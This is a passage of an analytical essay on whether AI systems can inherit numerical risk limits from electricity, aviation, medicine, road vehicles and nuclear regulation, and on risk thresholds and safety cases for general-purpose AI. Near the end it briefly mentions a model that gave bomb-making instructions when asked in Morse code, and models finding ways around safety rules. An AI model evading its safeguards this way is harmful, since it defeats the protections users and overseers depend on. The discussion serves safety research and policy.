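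As with non-inferiority margins, a plan prevents drift only if its criteria stay fixed. Fixed criteria carry a different risk, because a manufacturer that tests every version on the same scans may gradually fit the software to them. Measured performance would then stay high while performance on new patients declined.

### Electricity

Utilities have begun to develop their own evidence requirements. *SAFERai* is a project of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation that works with the power industry and has no regulatory authority. EPRI says the project will extend existing frameworks, including the concepts in North America's cybersecurity standards for the grid, without replacing them.

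Its main product will be a risk file for each important use of AI. The file records what the system is for, where its data came from, how well it performed in tests, who supervises it, and what would trigger a new assessment. Safeguards become stricter as the system gains authority. For example, software that can charge a battery without the operator's approval needs stricter safeguards than software that only advises the operator to charge it.

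EPRI also separates the supplier's evidence from the utility's. A supplier may show that its controller works well in general, but a utility might give it access to equipment it was never tested on, or fail to train the staff who supervise it. The risk file would help with this problem, which neither LOLE nor N-1 addresses, but it would not provide a limit. EPRI plans to release its full toolset in 2028.

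### Cars without drivers

ISO 26262, the car industry's long-standing standard for electronic faults, grades each hazard from A (the mildest) to D (the strictest). The grade depends on how badly the hazard could hurt people (severity, up to 3 points), how often the car is in a situation where it matters (exposure, up to 4) and how hard it would be for the driver to control (controllability, up to 3). A hazard that scores 10 gets a D. Each point below 10 lowers the grade by one step, and a hazard that scores 6 or less needs only ordinary quality control. Complete brake failure on a motorway would score 10. A fault with the same severity and exposure that nearly every driver could control would score 1 for controllability instead of 3, so its grade would be B.

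A car without a driver gets no such reduction, since nobody is there to take control. The standard also covers only malfunctions. A car that fails to recognise a pedestrian in dark clothing may have no faulty components and be working as designed. The MCAS software on the 737 MAX had the same kind of problem. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that safety engineers traditionally assumed a system was safe if it worked as intended. The industry has since added ISO 21448, a standard on the safety of the intended function, and more recent guidance on AI in road vehicles.

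McDermid and colleagues also doubt that a component's safety can easily be judged apart from its use. ISO 26262 allows suppliers to analyse a part without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier of one electric motor had to consider cars with a motor at every wheel, cars with one on the rear axle, and several other arrangements, which was harder than analysing a single real design. An AI developer who verifies a driving system for any car in any city would have to consider many more cases.

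None of these standards sets an acceptable rate of harm for the driving itself, but Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does so in words. It requires the government to write safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that their use makes roads safer overall. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

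The phrase resembles the test in British criminal law for careless driving. A court applies that test to one driver in one incident, but a verifier needs a rate. Suppose human drivers injure someone once in every million miles on average, and 40% of those injuries involve a driver who was drunk, exhausted or using a phone. Leaving those drivers out lowers the rate to about 0.6 per million miles, if they account for little of the total mileage. If another 20% of injuries involve speeding, leaving out speeding drivers too lowers it to about 0.4. The limit for the AI therefore depends on a choice of which drivers to exclude, which can't be made from accident statistics alone.

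### Who is hurt, and how

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that even a clear reduction in total deaths is not enough, because the vehicles might shift risk from some people to others. Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year, 80 in cars and 20 among pedestrians, and self-driving cars cut the deaths in cars to 40 but raise pedestrian deaths to 40. The total falls by a fifth, but pedestrians, who gain nothing from the technology, become twice as likely to die.

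Koopman's other objection is that a good average record should not excuse a computer for driving in a way we would call negligent in a person. A court will not excuse a driver who runs a red light and kills someone just because the driver had gone 30 years without an accident.

A harm specification could include both of these concerns. With π₀ as human driving, the developer could require for every group g of road users:

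death rate of g under π ≤ death rate of g under π₀

and separately limit how often the car breaks traffic rules. The British Act goes some way towards the latter, because a vehicle must be able to drive legally as well as safely, with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence.

Koopman's position could delay a technology that saves lives. If the imaginary city waits a year for engineers to make the cars safer around pedestrians, 20 more people die than if it had allowed them immediately. Their families could reasonably ask why an equal distribution of risk mattered more. But the city might get much of the benefit without shifting risk onto pedestrians if it first allowed the cars only on motorways, where there are few pedestrians. Neither "safer than a human driver" nor aviation's limit per flight hour settles whether to accept such a shift in risk, though the question arises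 less often in aviation because most of the people at risk are on board together.

### How the EU AI Act uses sector law

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on existing product law. It places its strictest technical requirements on "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs independent approval under certain EU laws, or if its use appears on a separate list, which includes safety components used to manage road traffic and electricity, gas and water supplies.

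As passed in 2024, the AI Act applies its requirements directly to AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys, alongside the existing law for those products. It largely leaves aircraft, cars, trains, ships' equipment and farm vehicles to their own regulators, who must take its requirements into account when they write new rules. Article 108 creates this duty for aviation, and EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out how the agency intends to meet it. EASA's proposed rules therefore take their topics, such as data quality and human oversight, from the AI Act and their limit on harm from aviation law.

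The EU AI Act sets no numerical failure rate. It requires providers to reduce risks until they can judge the remaining risk acceptable, and to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A sector with a numerical standard could use it to define those terms precisely. A company that makes AI for electricity networks has less guidance, because loss of load expectation (LOLE), the sector's reliability standard, was never meant for control software.

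Most of these duties don't apply yet. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June that the EU's member states had given final approval to amendments known as the Omnibus. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and postponed the high-risk duties. Systems on the list of uses, including those for electricity supply, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready.

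### Who writes the standards

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for most of those technical standards. Once the Commission accepts a standard, authorities presume that a company which follows it complies with the matching part of the Act. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would happen in the standards bodies, which have little experience of fundamental rights and give the public little influence.

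A technical standard can contain a value choice. A committee that defines "appropriate accuracy" for the stroke program has to decide how many false alarms are worth one extra detection. If the program works less well for women than for men, the committee also has to decide how large a difference to allow. Medical statistics can show the consequences of each option but not which consequences are acceptable.

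Taking part in such work also requires time and money. Organisations that join EPRI's project early to help shape the framework pay between $15,000 and $40,000 a year and contribute about 80 hours of expert time. EPRI says paying more buys no extra influence, and some public and non-profit bodies may be able to join by another route. Even so, a utility will find it much easier to take part than a group of its customers will. The European side of the aviation working group has two chairs, one from Airbus and one from the aerospace company Thales.

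Defenders of the system reply that a parliament can't write test procedures for every kind of product, and that the engineers who build the products know what is achievable. Legislators still set the aims, the Act calls for a balanced representation of interests, and the Commission can write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver adequate ones. The standards are also voluntary, but this is a weaker defence because a company that ignores them has to persuade the authorities that its own method is as good.

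Manufacturers would gain a great deal from a standard that covered flight controls, but the committee behind the aviation draft excluded every function above level C. This is some evidence that industry committees don't always choose the limit that suits them. But aviation may be unusual, because its manufacturers suffer badly from any crash and have worked under close supervision for decades.

A committee can also write a standard that covers only the process and leaves each manufacturer to decide how much harm to allow, as ISO 14971 does for medical devices.

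## Does inheriting a regulator's number settle the value judgement?

A regulator's number settles the value judgement only if the AI system does roughly the job the regulator had in mind, for the same people. Any limit on harm depends on what people get in return, what alternatives they have and whether they had a choice, and an AI system can change all of these while the number stays the same. Even then, the regulator's number is usually a better starting point than one the developer chose.

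### The case for deferring to the regulator

An accountable regulator has a better claim than an AI company to decide how many hours of shortfall or how many crashes are too many. The company profits from a loose limit, and the people who would suffer have no vote in its decisions. A regulator can also revise its limits, as the FDA did for diabetes drugs.

People also plan around existing limits. A factory owner who decides not to buy a backup generator is relying on the grid to stay about as dependable as its planners intend. An AI company that set its own limit could upset those plans, even if its limit was sensible.

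Consistency is another reason to keep the number. If 3 hours of expected shortfall a year are acceptable when people run the grid, it is hard to see why they should be unacceptable when software runs it, since the outages affect homes in the same way.

In *Acceptable Risk*, Baruch Fischhoff (1994), a psychologist who studies decisions about risk, explains why nearly everyone involved would like a fixed limit. Designers would get a clear target. Regulators could argue about values once, when they set the standard, and then leave their technical staff to check compliance mechanically. The public could judge how well the rules protect it without understanding the technology. Settling the values in advance helps a verifier even more than it helps regulators, because a verifier can't make political decisions.

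Defenders of numerical limits can also argue that people rarely discuss values carefully when there is no number. An inspector still decides whether a plant is safe enough, but outsiders can't easily check whether she treated two plants alike. A published calculation gives critics something more specific to challenge than a promise to keep the grid "acceptably reliable". Britain's expert panel, for example, could tell the government that the inputs to the 3-hour standard were out of date because the government had published them.

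These are good reasons to prefer a regulator's number to a developer's, but weaker reasons to think that a number set for one decision suits another. Fischhoff himself argues that no single level of risk can be right for every technology.

### What accident records reveal

One argument for borrowing a regulator's number is that society has lived with the sector's level of risk for decades and must therefore find it acceptable. The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to make this inference precise in a 1969 paper in *Science*. He compared the risks of various activities with their benefits and looked for the trade-off that society had apparently accepted.

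According to Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, Starr assumed that accident records show consistent patterns and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to be used for prediction. He tentatively concluded that people seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. The acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous.

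Otway and Cohen reanalysed the same data and couldn't reproduce the cube law. For voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8, so doubling the benefit makes about 3.5 times the risk acceptable. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had not measured the benefit for one of them, natural hazards. The other three gave roughly a sixth power, so doubling the benefit would make about 64 times the risk acceptable. The two new curves also crossed, so there is no single ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk.

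The results depended heavily on how Starr measured benefits. His evidence included the wages of miners, who earned more in more dangerous mines. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as ordinary pay for the work, the relationship between the remaining pay and the risk became almost linear. Starr also valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, but another reasonable method gave about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000.

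Even perfect data would not show that people approved of the risks they took. Starr noted that Americans travelled more by car as driving became safer, and he thought the risk had levelled off at a point society found acceptable. Otway and Cohen point out that disposable income grew about fourfold while car travel grew about sevenfold. People may have bought cars because they could now afford them.

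In January 1970 Joshua Lederberg, a biologist at Stanford, also criticised Starr's paper in the newspapers, objecting to its comparison of nuclear and conventional power. As he described it, Starr attributed four deaths a year to each large conventional power station and assumed that a nuclear catastrophe would cause ten fatal cancers. On those figures, a nuclear station could have a catastrophe every two and a half years and be no deadlier than a conventional one. Its owners would need at least thirty years between catastrophes to protect their investment.

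Starr replied in a letter (1970). He said he had described the trade-offs that society had made in practice, and had not tried to establish or advocate criteria for what it should value. He said he had used the power stations to show that protecting an investment can require more safety than the public demands. He also warned against "policies drawn from the viscera rather than from the brain" and defended the attempt to calculate.

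This is a fair defence of Starr's research, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to borrow a number. If the accident record only describes the level of risk society has put up with, the developer who writes that level into a specification is the one declaring it acceptable.

### Tolerated or accepted

Later in the 1970s, psychologists tested the difference by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members generally considered the current risks too high, and their ratings of risk had little to do with their ratings of benefit. The two were related only after the researchers adjusted each risk to the level the members would find acceptable. The group was small and unrepresentative, but its answers are what one would expect from people who put up with risks they never agreed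 to.

Fischhoff argues that people choose between courses of action and accept a risk only as part of the one they choose. A driver may take an extra risk to overtake a slow car, and on another night delay the trip home until well after the bars have closed. Neither decision shows a level of risk that the driver accepts in general.

The US Environmental Protection Agency came to a similar conclusion about regulations. After a court case about vinyl chloride, an industrial pollutant, it had to determine an acceptable risk for a type of factory. It surveyed the risks people face and the standards other bodies used, and found no fixed level of risk that was acceptable in every case. It thought the acceptable level could depend on how severe and reversible the harm was, whether people had chosen the risk, whether anyone compensated them, and what the alternatives were.

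Alternatives matter a great deal for AI because they change quickly. An automated insulin system that causes a third as many comas as injections do is a good choice at first. If a rival system later causes a tenth as many comas as the first system, the first becomes hard to defend, even though its failure rate hasn't changed.

People may also judge a machine more harshly than a person who does the same amount of harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, who thought that even 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster, compared with Germany's roughly 3,200 road deaths a year. Bloomfield and Rushby say it is widely accepted that such cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. American drivers have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. At an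 average of 25 miles an hour, the target would be about 0.25 to 2.5 fatal accidents per billion hours, close to aviation's limit for a single catastrophic failure condition.

If a government took this attitude and held out for a hundredfold improvement, 2,880 more people would die each year it waited than if it accepted a tenfold improvement, from 3,200 deaths a year to 320. Still, the attitude is partly reasonable, because a driver has some control over the risk, while the passenger in a driverless car has none and the company that makes the car profits from it. A government that ignores such differences may also lose the technology after one bad accident. Cruise, a driverless taxi company, lost its licence in San Francisco after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path, though Bloomfield and Rushby think the company's poor response to the accident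 probably contributed.

### Everyone, or society as a whole

Fischhoff proposes calling a technology acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead adds up everyone's gains and losses and approves a project if the total is positive. The winners could then compensate the losers, but nothing obliges them to.

An AI grid controller might save each of 1,000 households £20 a year by allowing slightly more power cuts. The extra cuts would do £5,000 of harm to another household, where someone depends on an electric ventilator. The net gain is £15,000, so the controller passes a cost-benefit test. It fails Fischhoff's test unless somebody uses part of the saving to buy that household a backup battery.

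The 3-hour standard doesn't reflect this problem because its calculation uses an average value for lost electricity. Under the government's formula, a customer who values a kilowatt-hour at £100 instead of £16.95 would want a limit of about half an hour. But a grid has only one LOLE, so that customer gets the limit calculated from the average value.

A limit on individual risk, such as the maximum risk at a factory's boundary, protects people better than a limit on average risk does, but it can still treat very different situations as equal. Fischhoff compares a worker who chooses to live by the factory gate for the cheap housing and short commute with a child whose parents couldn't afford to move when the factory arrived. The child faces the same risk as the worker but gets no benefit in return.

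If regulators applied Fischhoff's test strictly, one badly affected person could block almost anything. He therefore treats the result as a presumption that people can dispute. If a technology fails, its supporters have to improve the trade-off for the people it hurts or explain why it deserves an exemption. If it passes, its opponents have to explain why it should face a stricter test. He also concedes that nobody can interview everyone for as long as the test would require, and that experts can't substitute their own guesses about what the public wants.

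A borrowed number could reasonably have the same status. A developer who wants a looser limit would have to justify it, and so would residents who want a stricter one. They might do so by showing that the AI changes who benefits or who is at risk.

Limits that developers combine from several regulators may also rest on conflicting principles. Fischhoff notes that an American presidential order required a cost-benefit analysis of major federal regulations, while the court in the vinyl chloride case barred the Environmental Protection Agency from considering cost when it set the acceptable risk. Britain's 3-hour limit came from a calculation of costs, but aviation's one-in-a-billion limit did not. A specification that contained both would rest on two incompatible ways of valuing reliability.

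### The duty that comes with the limit

A developer who borrows a regulator's limit can easily omit the duty to make the system as safe as is reasonably practicable. Britain's nuclear regulator expects operators to meet this duty. In the late 1980s, Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out a framework for the risks of nuclear power stations, which it later applied to other industries. Under this framework, a risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below about 1 in a million a year, the Executive doesn't usually ask for further action. Between these levels the risk is "tolerable", but only if the operator has met that duty.

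Fischhoff explains that in this framework, a "tolerable" risk is one that people accept until they can find a better trade-off. The operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

A chemical plant with an AI controller might have 200 neighbours, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there. That risk is half the limit for the public. An extra sensor would halve the risk, saving an expected 0.1 lives over the sensor's 20-year life. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the sensor is worth £200,000. At a price of £300,000 it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator would probably still have to install it, since the cost is only one and a half times the benefit.

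A developer who borrowed only the 1 in 10,000 limit would treat the highest risk the framework normally tolerates as a satisfactory target.

The duty can go into a specification, at least roughly. Let c be the cost of a design, r the expected number of deaths, V the value of preventing one, and k the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. Then for every available alternative π′ that is safer than π:

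c(π′) − c(π) > k × V × (r(π) − r(π′))

If k is 3, the plant could omit the sensor only if the sensor cost more than £600,000. A verifier can check this condition against a finite list of alternatives, so the system can still stop optimising. But the law doesn't supply a value for k. A developer who borrows the regulator's judgement still has to choose k, decide which alternatives to list, and add to the list as better equipment becomes available.

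### How numbers lose their history

A number's meaning can also change as people copy it. The best-known case is the "one in a million" cancer risk, whose history the toxicologist Kathryn Kelly traced in a 1991 paper. In 1973, following a suggestion by two statisticians, the FDA proposed a lifetime risk of one in 100 million as the limit for residues of cancer-causing animal drugs in food. It settled on one in a million in 1977. The agency meant a risk small enough to treat as practically zero. Other agencies later used the figure for purposes such as cleaning up polluted land, and many people came to regard it as the definition of an acceptable risk.

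The change matters because a risk slightly above a "practically zero" figure isn't necessarily unacceptable, though somebody should look at it more closely. It is also easy to overlook the period a figure covers. The one-in-a-million cancer risk is for a lifetime of about 70 years, while the Health and Safety Executive's one in a million is for a single year. A developer who confused them would be wrong by a factor of about 70.

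The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that institutions turn to fixed quantitative rules when outsiders don't trust their judgement. American army engineers, for example, developed strict cost-benefit methods for dams and waterways while politicians and rival agencies were challenging their decisions. An AI company that wants to control a power grid is in a similar position, and a regulator's number would help it answer critics. The number may still be right, and a fixed rule can prevent favouritism and give outsiders something to check. But a company can use a number to end an argument even if it is the wrong number for the job.

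People now cite aviation's one-in-a-billion failure rate without the practices that make it believable. The sociologist John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that tests and calculations can't establish such a low rate by themselves. In his account, airliners are so reliable largely because manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from long experience, including thorough accident investigations, though people give much of the credit to the calculations.

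Bloomfield and Rushby have more faith in the industry's engineering methods. They describe how initial confidence in careful development lets the evidence build up in stages. Testing before service only has to support a claim about the first year, when few aircraft are flying. That year's experience then supports a larger claim about the next, and so on through the life of the fleet.

An AI developer who adopts a regulator's figure doesn't inherit that initial confidence, and frequent updates would prevent the slow pace of design change that Downer considers essential.

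Defenders of the calculation can reply that it was never meant to be used alone. It makes engineers search for shared causes of failure and lets them compare designs. They can also use it to reject bad designs reliably, even if it can't prove that a good one is safe. A verifier could likewise use the one-in-a-billion limit to rule out controllers that fail to meet it even in the world model.

### Which judgements transfer

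Some parts of a standard transfer to AI much more easily than others. In the table, "keep" means the regulator's judgement still makes sense for an AI system that does the same job.

| Part | Grid: 3 hours of LOLE a year | Aviation: one in a billion per flight hour | Medicine: a margin of 10 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm counted | Keep for buying capacity, decide again for running the grid | Keep | Keep if the trial measures the same outcome |
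| Exposure unit | Keep, unless people come to depend on electricity much more | Keep for passengers, decide again for people on the ground | Keep for one version, decide again for a series |
| Limit | Decide again, because the costs behind it are old | Keep for airliners, decide again for much simpler aircraft | Decide again if the usual treatment has changed |
| Apportionment | Decide again | Keep the limit for each condition, decide the AI's share | Decide again |
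| Evidence accepted | Decide again | Decide again | Keep the trial, add rules for updates |
| Who bears the risk | Customers, who can't choose another grid | Passengers by choice, people on the ground without one | Patients, who can usually refuse |

The regulator's definition of harm mostly carries over to AI, since a crash is the same harm whether a person or software is flying. The apportionment of the permitted risk hardly carries over, because nobody set aside a share for software that makes decisions.

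The right limit can depend on who bears the risk. The calculation behind Britain's 3-hour standard works because customers both pay for the spare capacity and suffer the shortfalls. A private company might instead run the grid with an AI system that needs less capacity, keep 80% of the saving and pass on 20%. For each kilowatt of capacity removed, customers would then save £9.44 a year instead of £47.18, but an hour of shortfall would still cost them £16.95. They would break even at about 0.56 hours of shortfall a year. If the company ran the grid at 3 hours, it would comply with the official standard while its customers lost money.

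People on the ground below an aircraft bear a risk they didn't choose and may get nothing in return. Lederberg made a similar point about nuclear power. He could pay extra for safe wiring to lower his risk from ordinary electricity, but he wasn't sure where he could emigrate to escape a nuclear accident. Otway and Cohen agree that personal control and the ability to avoid a risk matter, though they found no basis for Starr's factor of 1,000. A limit that regulators worked out mainly with airliners in mind may therefore be too loose for people living under a busy air-taxi route.

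Lederberg wanted the companies that profit from untried technologies to bear the risk, through measures such as liability for damages and compulsory insurance. A grid company that had to pay customers £17,000 for every megawatt-hour they lost would have a reason to stay well below the 3-hour limit. But money would be little use to someone whose ventilator had stopped, so a payment can't replace the limit.

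Consent is strongest in medicine, but it doesn't transfer with the margin. Volunteers in a trial of AI dosing know that software may choose their dose, and they can leave. If the hospital later adopts the software for everyone, a patient can refuse the drug but may be unable to have a doctor choose the dose. The 10-point margin would rest on the same kind of consent only if the hospital kept offering doctor-chosen doses and told patients about that option.

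### ARIA's research on acceptable risk

ARIA treated these questions as open. When it announced its call for social research, it compared the guarantees it wanted to those people have "come to expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation". Yet in October 2024 the same programme, which Ammann now directs, offered £3.4 million for work that included finding out how people could decide together on acceptable risk limits. ARIA would have had little reason to fund this part of the research if existing standards had already answered that question for the areas it had in mind, which included energy, transport and healthcare.

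In the call, ARIA asked for ways to involve representative members of the public in decisions about specifications and risk limits, and for methods of reaching a decision when people's goals and tolerance of risk can't be reconciled. It set aside another £1 million for later studies of the technology's effects on society. Ammann's programme went on to fund six teams from fields including economics, law and practical philosophy. One project applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision.

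Choosing how to combine people's preferences into one limit is also a value judgement, because different methods give different results. If three groups of equal size want limits of 1, 3 and 8 hours of shortfall a year, the average is 4 hours and the median is 3. Fischhoff's rule that everyone must find the result acceptable gives 1, if each group would reject anything looser than its own figure. The average also rewards exaggeration. If the third group asks for 20 hours instead of 8, the average rises to 8, the limit that group actually wants. The median stays at 3, but it does not reflect how strongly people feel, even if the first group includes everyone on a ventilator.

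ARIA kept this aim when it turned to cybersecurity. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk, and asks how to make those choices legitimate to the people they affect. Success would mean specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". A borrowed standard might meet that test, but someone would have to ask those people to find out. Deliberation has weaknesses too, since few people have time for it and the organisers choose the questions. An existing limit would give participants something concrete to discuss.

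### What a borrowed specification should record

A developer who borrows a limit can at least keep its history attached to it. The record should name the source and the date, give the reasons for the number, report who disagreed, and state what would trigger a review. For Britain's standard, it might look like this:

| Entry | Britain's 3-hour standard |
|---|---|
| Source | The UK Government's methodology, including its rule that a shortfall begins with the first emergency measure |
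| Date | Calculated in 2013, confirmed by ministers in July 2026 |
| Reasons | The yearly cost of a new gas turbine divided by the average value of lost electricity, which gives 2.78 hours, rounded to 3 |
| Dissent | The expert panel asked the government to revisit the standard in 2025 and 2026, and consultants questioned whether LOLE still captures the main risks |
| Conditions for review | New estimates of either cost, a change in who receives the savings, or use of the limit for anything other than planning capacity |

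A developer who knows the reasons for a number can tell which changes would affect it. If the cost of new capacity doubled, the same calculation would give about 5.6 hours, but a developer who had recorded only the 3-hour figure would not know that. If the reasons are missing, as they are for the diabetes limits of 1.8 and 1.3, the record should say so, because a developer can't tell whether an unexplained number still applies.

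Recording dissent helps people who lost the original argument. Small businesses would have had a limit of 1.33 hours if it had been based on their own valuation of electricity. If an AI controller later serves a district of mostly small businesses, those businesses can cite that figure without repeating the survey.

The tools that ARIA is funding could hold this kind of record. Ammann wants them to preserve abandoned alternatives as well as successful ones, reveal hidden assumptions, and let people inspect where a choice came from. A developer could also link the proof to the record, so that the system loses its permission to operate when the source withdraws the standard. The FDA's withdrawal of its diabetes limits would have triggered this rule.

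Someone independent of the developer should decide when a condition for review has been met. The developer may have to stop a profitable system during the review, and so has a reason to conclude that nothing important has changed.

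## Can borrowed standards cover general-purpose AI?

A borrowed standard can cover a general-purpose AI system in one job at a time, but not the system as a whole. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, and no sector regulator has set a limit for something that does all of these. Some researchers therefore want to keep the form of sector standards but drop their numerical limits. The researchers' main proposals don't yet include a numerical limit for AI.

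### What makes a sector standard usable

Sector standards work because the task is bounded, engineers know most of the ways it can go wrong, exposure has a natural unit, and past accidents show roughly what rate is achievable. Aviation meets all four conditions. An airliner carries people between airports, its manufacturer lists the catastrophic failure conditions, regulators measure exposure in flight hours, and the one-in-a-billion limit started from a record of about one severe accident per million hours.

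Safety engineers normally begin by stating what a system is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it, but general-purpose AI has no bounded task. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations don't list misuses of their AI systematically, and that there is little guidance on where such a system begins and ends. One company may train a model, another adapt it to read X-rays, and a hospital connect it to patient records. If the hospital's version harms someone, it is unclear whether the harm counts against the limit for the first company, the second or the hospital.

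The list of harms is also open-ended. Nuclear regulators can require a plant to survive a fixed list of accidents, such as a major break in a coolant pipe. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) consider such a list unworkable for advanced AI because the models have too many uses, acquire abilities nobody predicted, and can find ways around safety rules. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes an odd failure in a recent AI system, which consistently gave instructions for building bombs if the user asked in Morse code. Nobody discovered this until after the system's release.

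No exposure unit fits well either. If a model holds a billion conversations a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow one every day. A stricter limit would help, but it would still count a request for a recipe the same as a week of work with access to a company's servers. Some risks may hardly depend on the amount of use, since one good answer to one terrorist could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

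*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that there is little data from past AI incidents, so risk estimates have to rely on modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable. Nobody wants to wait for the worst harms to occur to collect more data.

All four conditions can hold again when the model does a narrower job. If a hospital uses a general model only to choose insulin doses, the harms are high and low blood glucose, the exposure unit is a patient-year, and doctors have long experience with both harms. A borrowed limit could then cover the dosing, but not anything else the model might do with access to the hospital's network.

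### Keeping the form without the number

The Singapore Consensus came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. In it, Song and colleagues write that quantitative bounds on risk could provide assurances "akin to existing industry standards for systems such as jet engines and nuclear reactors". They also concede that current methods can't provide strong assurance about frontier systems (the most capable general-purpose models). They hope for evidence as strong as those industries have but don't suggest a failure rate.

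Koessler and colleagues propose risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm that a company may accept when it decides whether to train or release a model. A threshold might require that a model add no more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage. They leave both numbers blank. Their only figure for AI, a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon, illustrates what a company might be accepting when it releases a model, but they don't recommend it as a limit.

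A risk limit can't simply be copied from one list of risks to another. American regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from rocket launches: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is about the same total. Applying the new limit to each danger separately would triple the permitted risk.

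AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. For example, a company might require extra safeguards once a model can give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but they show only that harm is possible, not how likely it is. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

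The estimates have a long way to go. Touzet and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(the misuse causes harm)

Suppose experts put these at 20%, 5% and 5% for a year. Multiplying them gives a risk of 1 in 2,000. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 54,000 to 1 in 74. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 falls inside that range, so the calculation can't show whether the model meets it. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore sort likelihood and severity into broad bands.

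A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to choose the lower estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon, so that no single assessor could easily steer the overall estimate. They think regulators have the best claim to set the thresholds in the end, but want companies to start experimenting now.

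Ziosi and colleagues describe another departure from sector practice. Many AI companies now consider only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Companies may choose different baselines, such as people without AI, their own previous model or a competitor's model. If each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases can multiply the risk by 2.6, even though every release passes. Successive non-inferiority trials can drift in the same way.

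### What five industries have in common

Touzet and colleagues compared how five industries assess safety. Every one of them combines fixed requirements with estimates of probability, in different proportions.

| Industry | Fixed requirement | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Survive a listed accident even if a safety system also fails | Estimate how often thousands of possible accident sequences would occur |
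| Aviation | Climb safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Rate each hazard by likelihood and severity |
| Finance | Survive a set scenario, such as a severe recession | Estimate the loss on all but the worst few days, and the average loss on those days |
| US Navy submarines | Show by measurement and testing that the hull stays watertight | Only for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |
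| Cybersecurity | Score known weaknesses, mainly by severity | Estimate yearly losses in money, largely for insurers |

The submarine programme is the hardest to borrow a failure rate from, because it doesn't accept probability estimates as evidence for certification, on the grounds that nobody can verify them. The nuclear industry, by contrast, came to rely more on such estimates after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, in which several equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that was hard to capture in a fixed list of accidents.

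From this comparison, Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI also needs both. They argue that some AI risks are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove it. This is stricter than the practice they describe, in which a reactor has to survive a listed pipe break but the regulator still accepts some chance of a meltdown from other causes. A proof also can't bring the real risk to zero, because the world model may be wrong. More practically, they conclude that today's models can't supply the fixed part at all, because training produces them without a design that engineers can check piece by piece. They therefore call for more research on verifiable AI, including guaranteed safe AI. They leave policymakers to decide how much risk is tolerable.

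### Borrowing the argument

AI developers have also borrowed the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry introduced it formally in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the versions that researchers have written for frontier AI. These researchers justify the method partly by its record in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record is no reason to use the method if AI developers leave out the practices behind its success.

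In those industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until they retire the system. The AI versions are mostly arguments, made when a model is ready for release, that tests have found no dangerous capability. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

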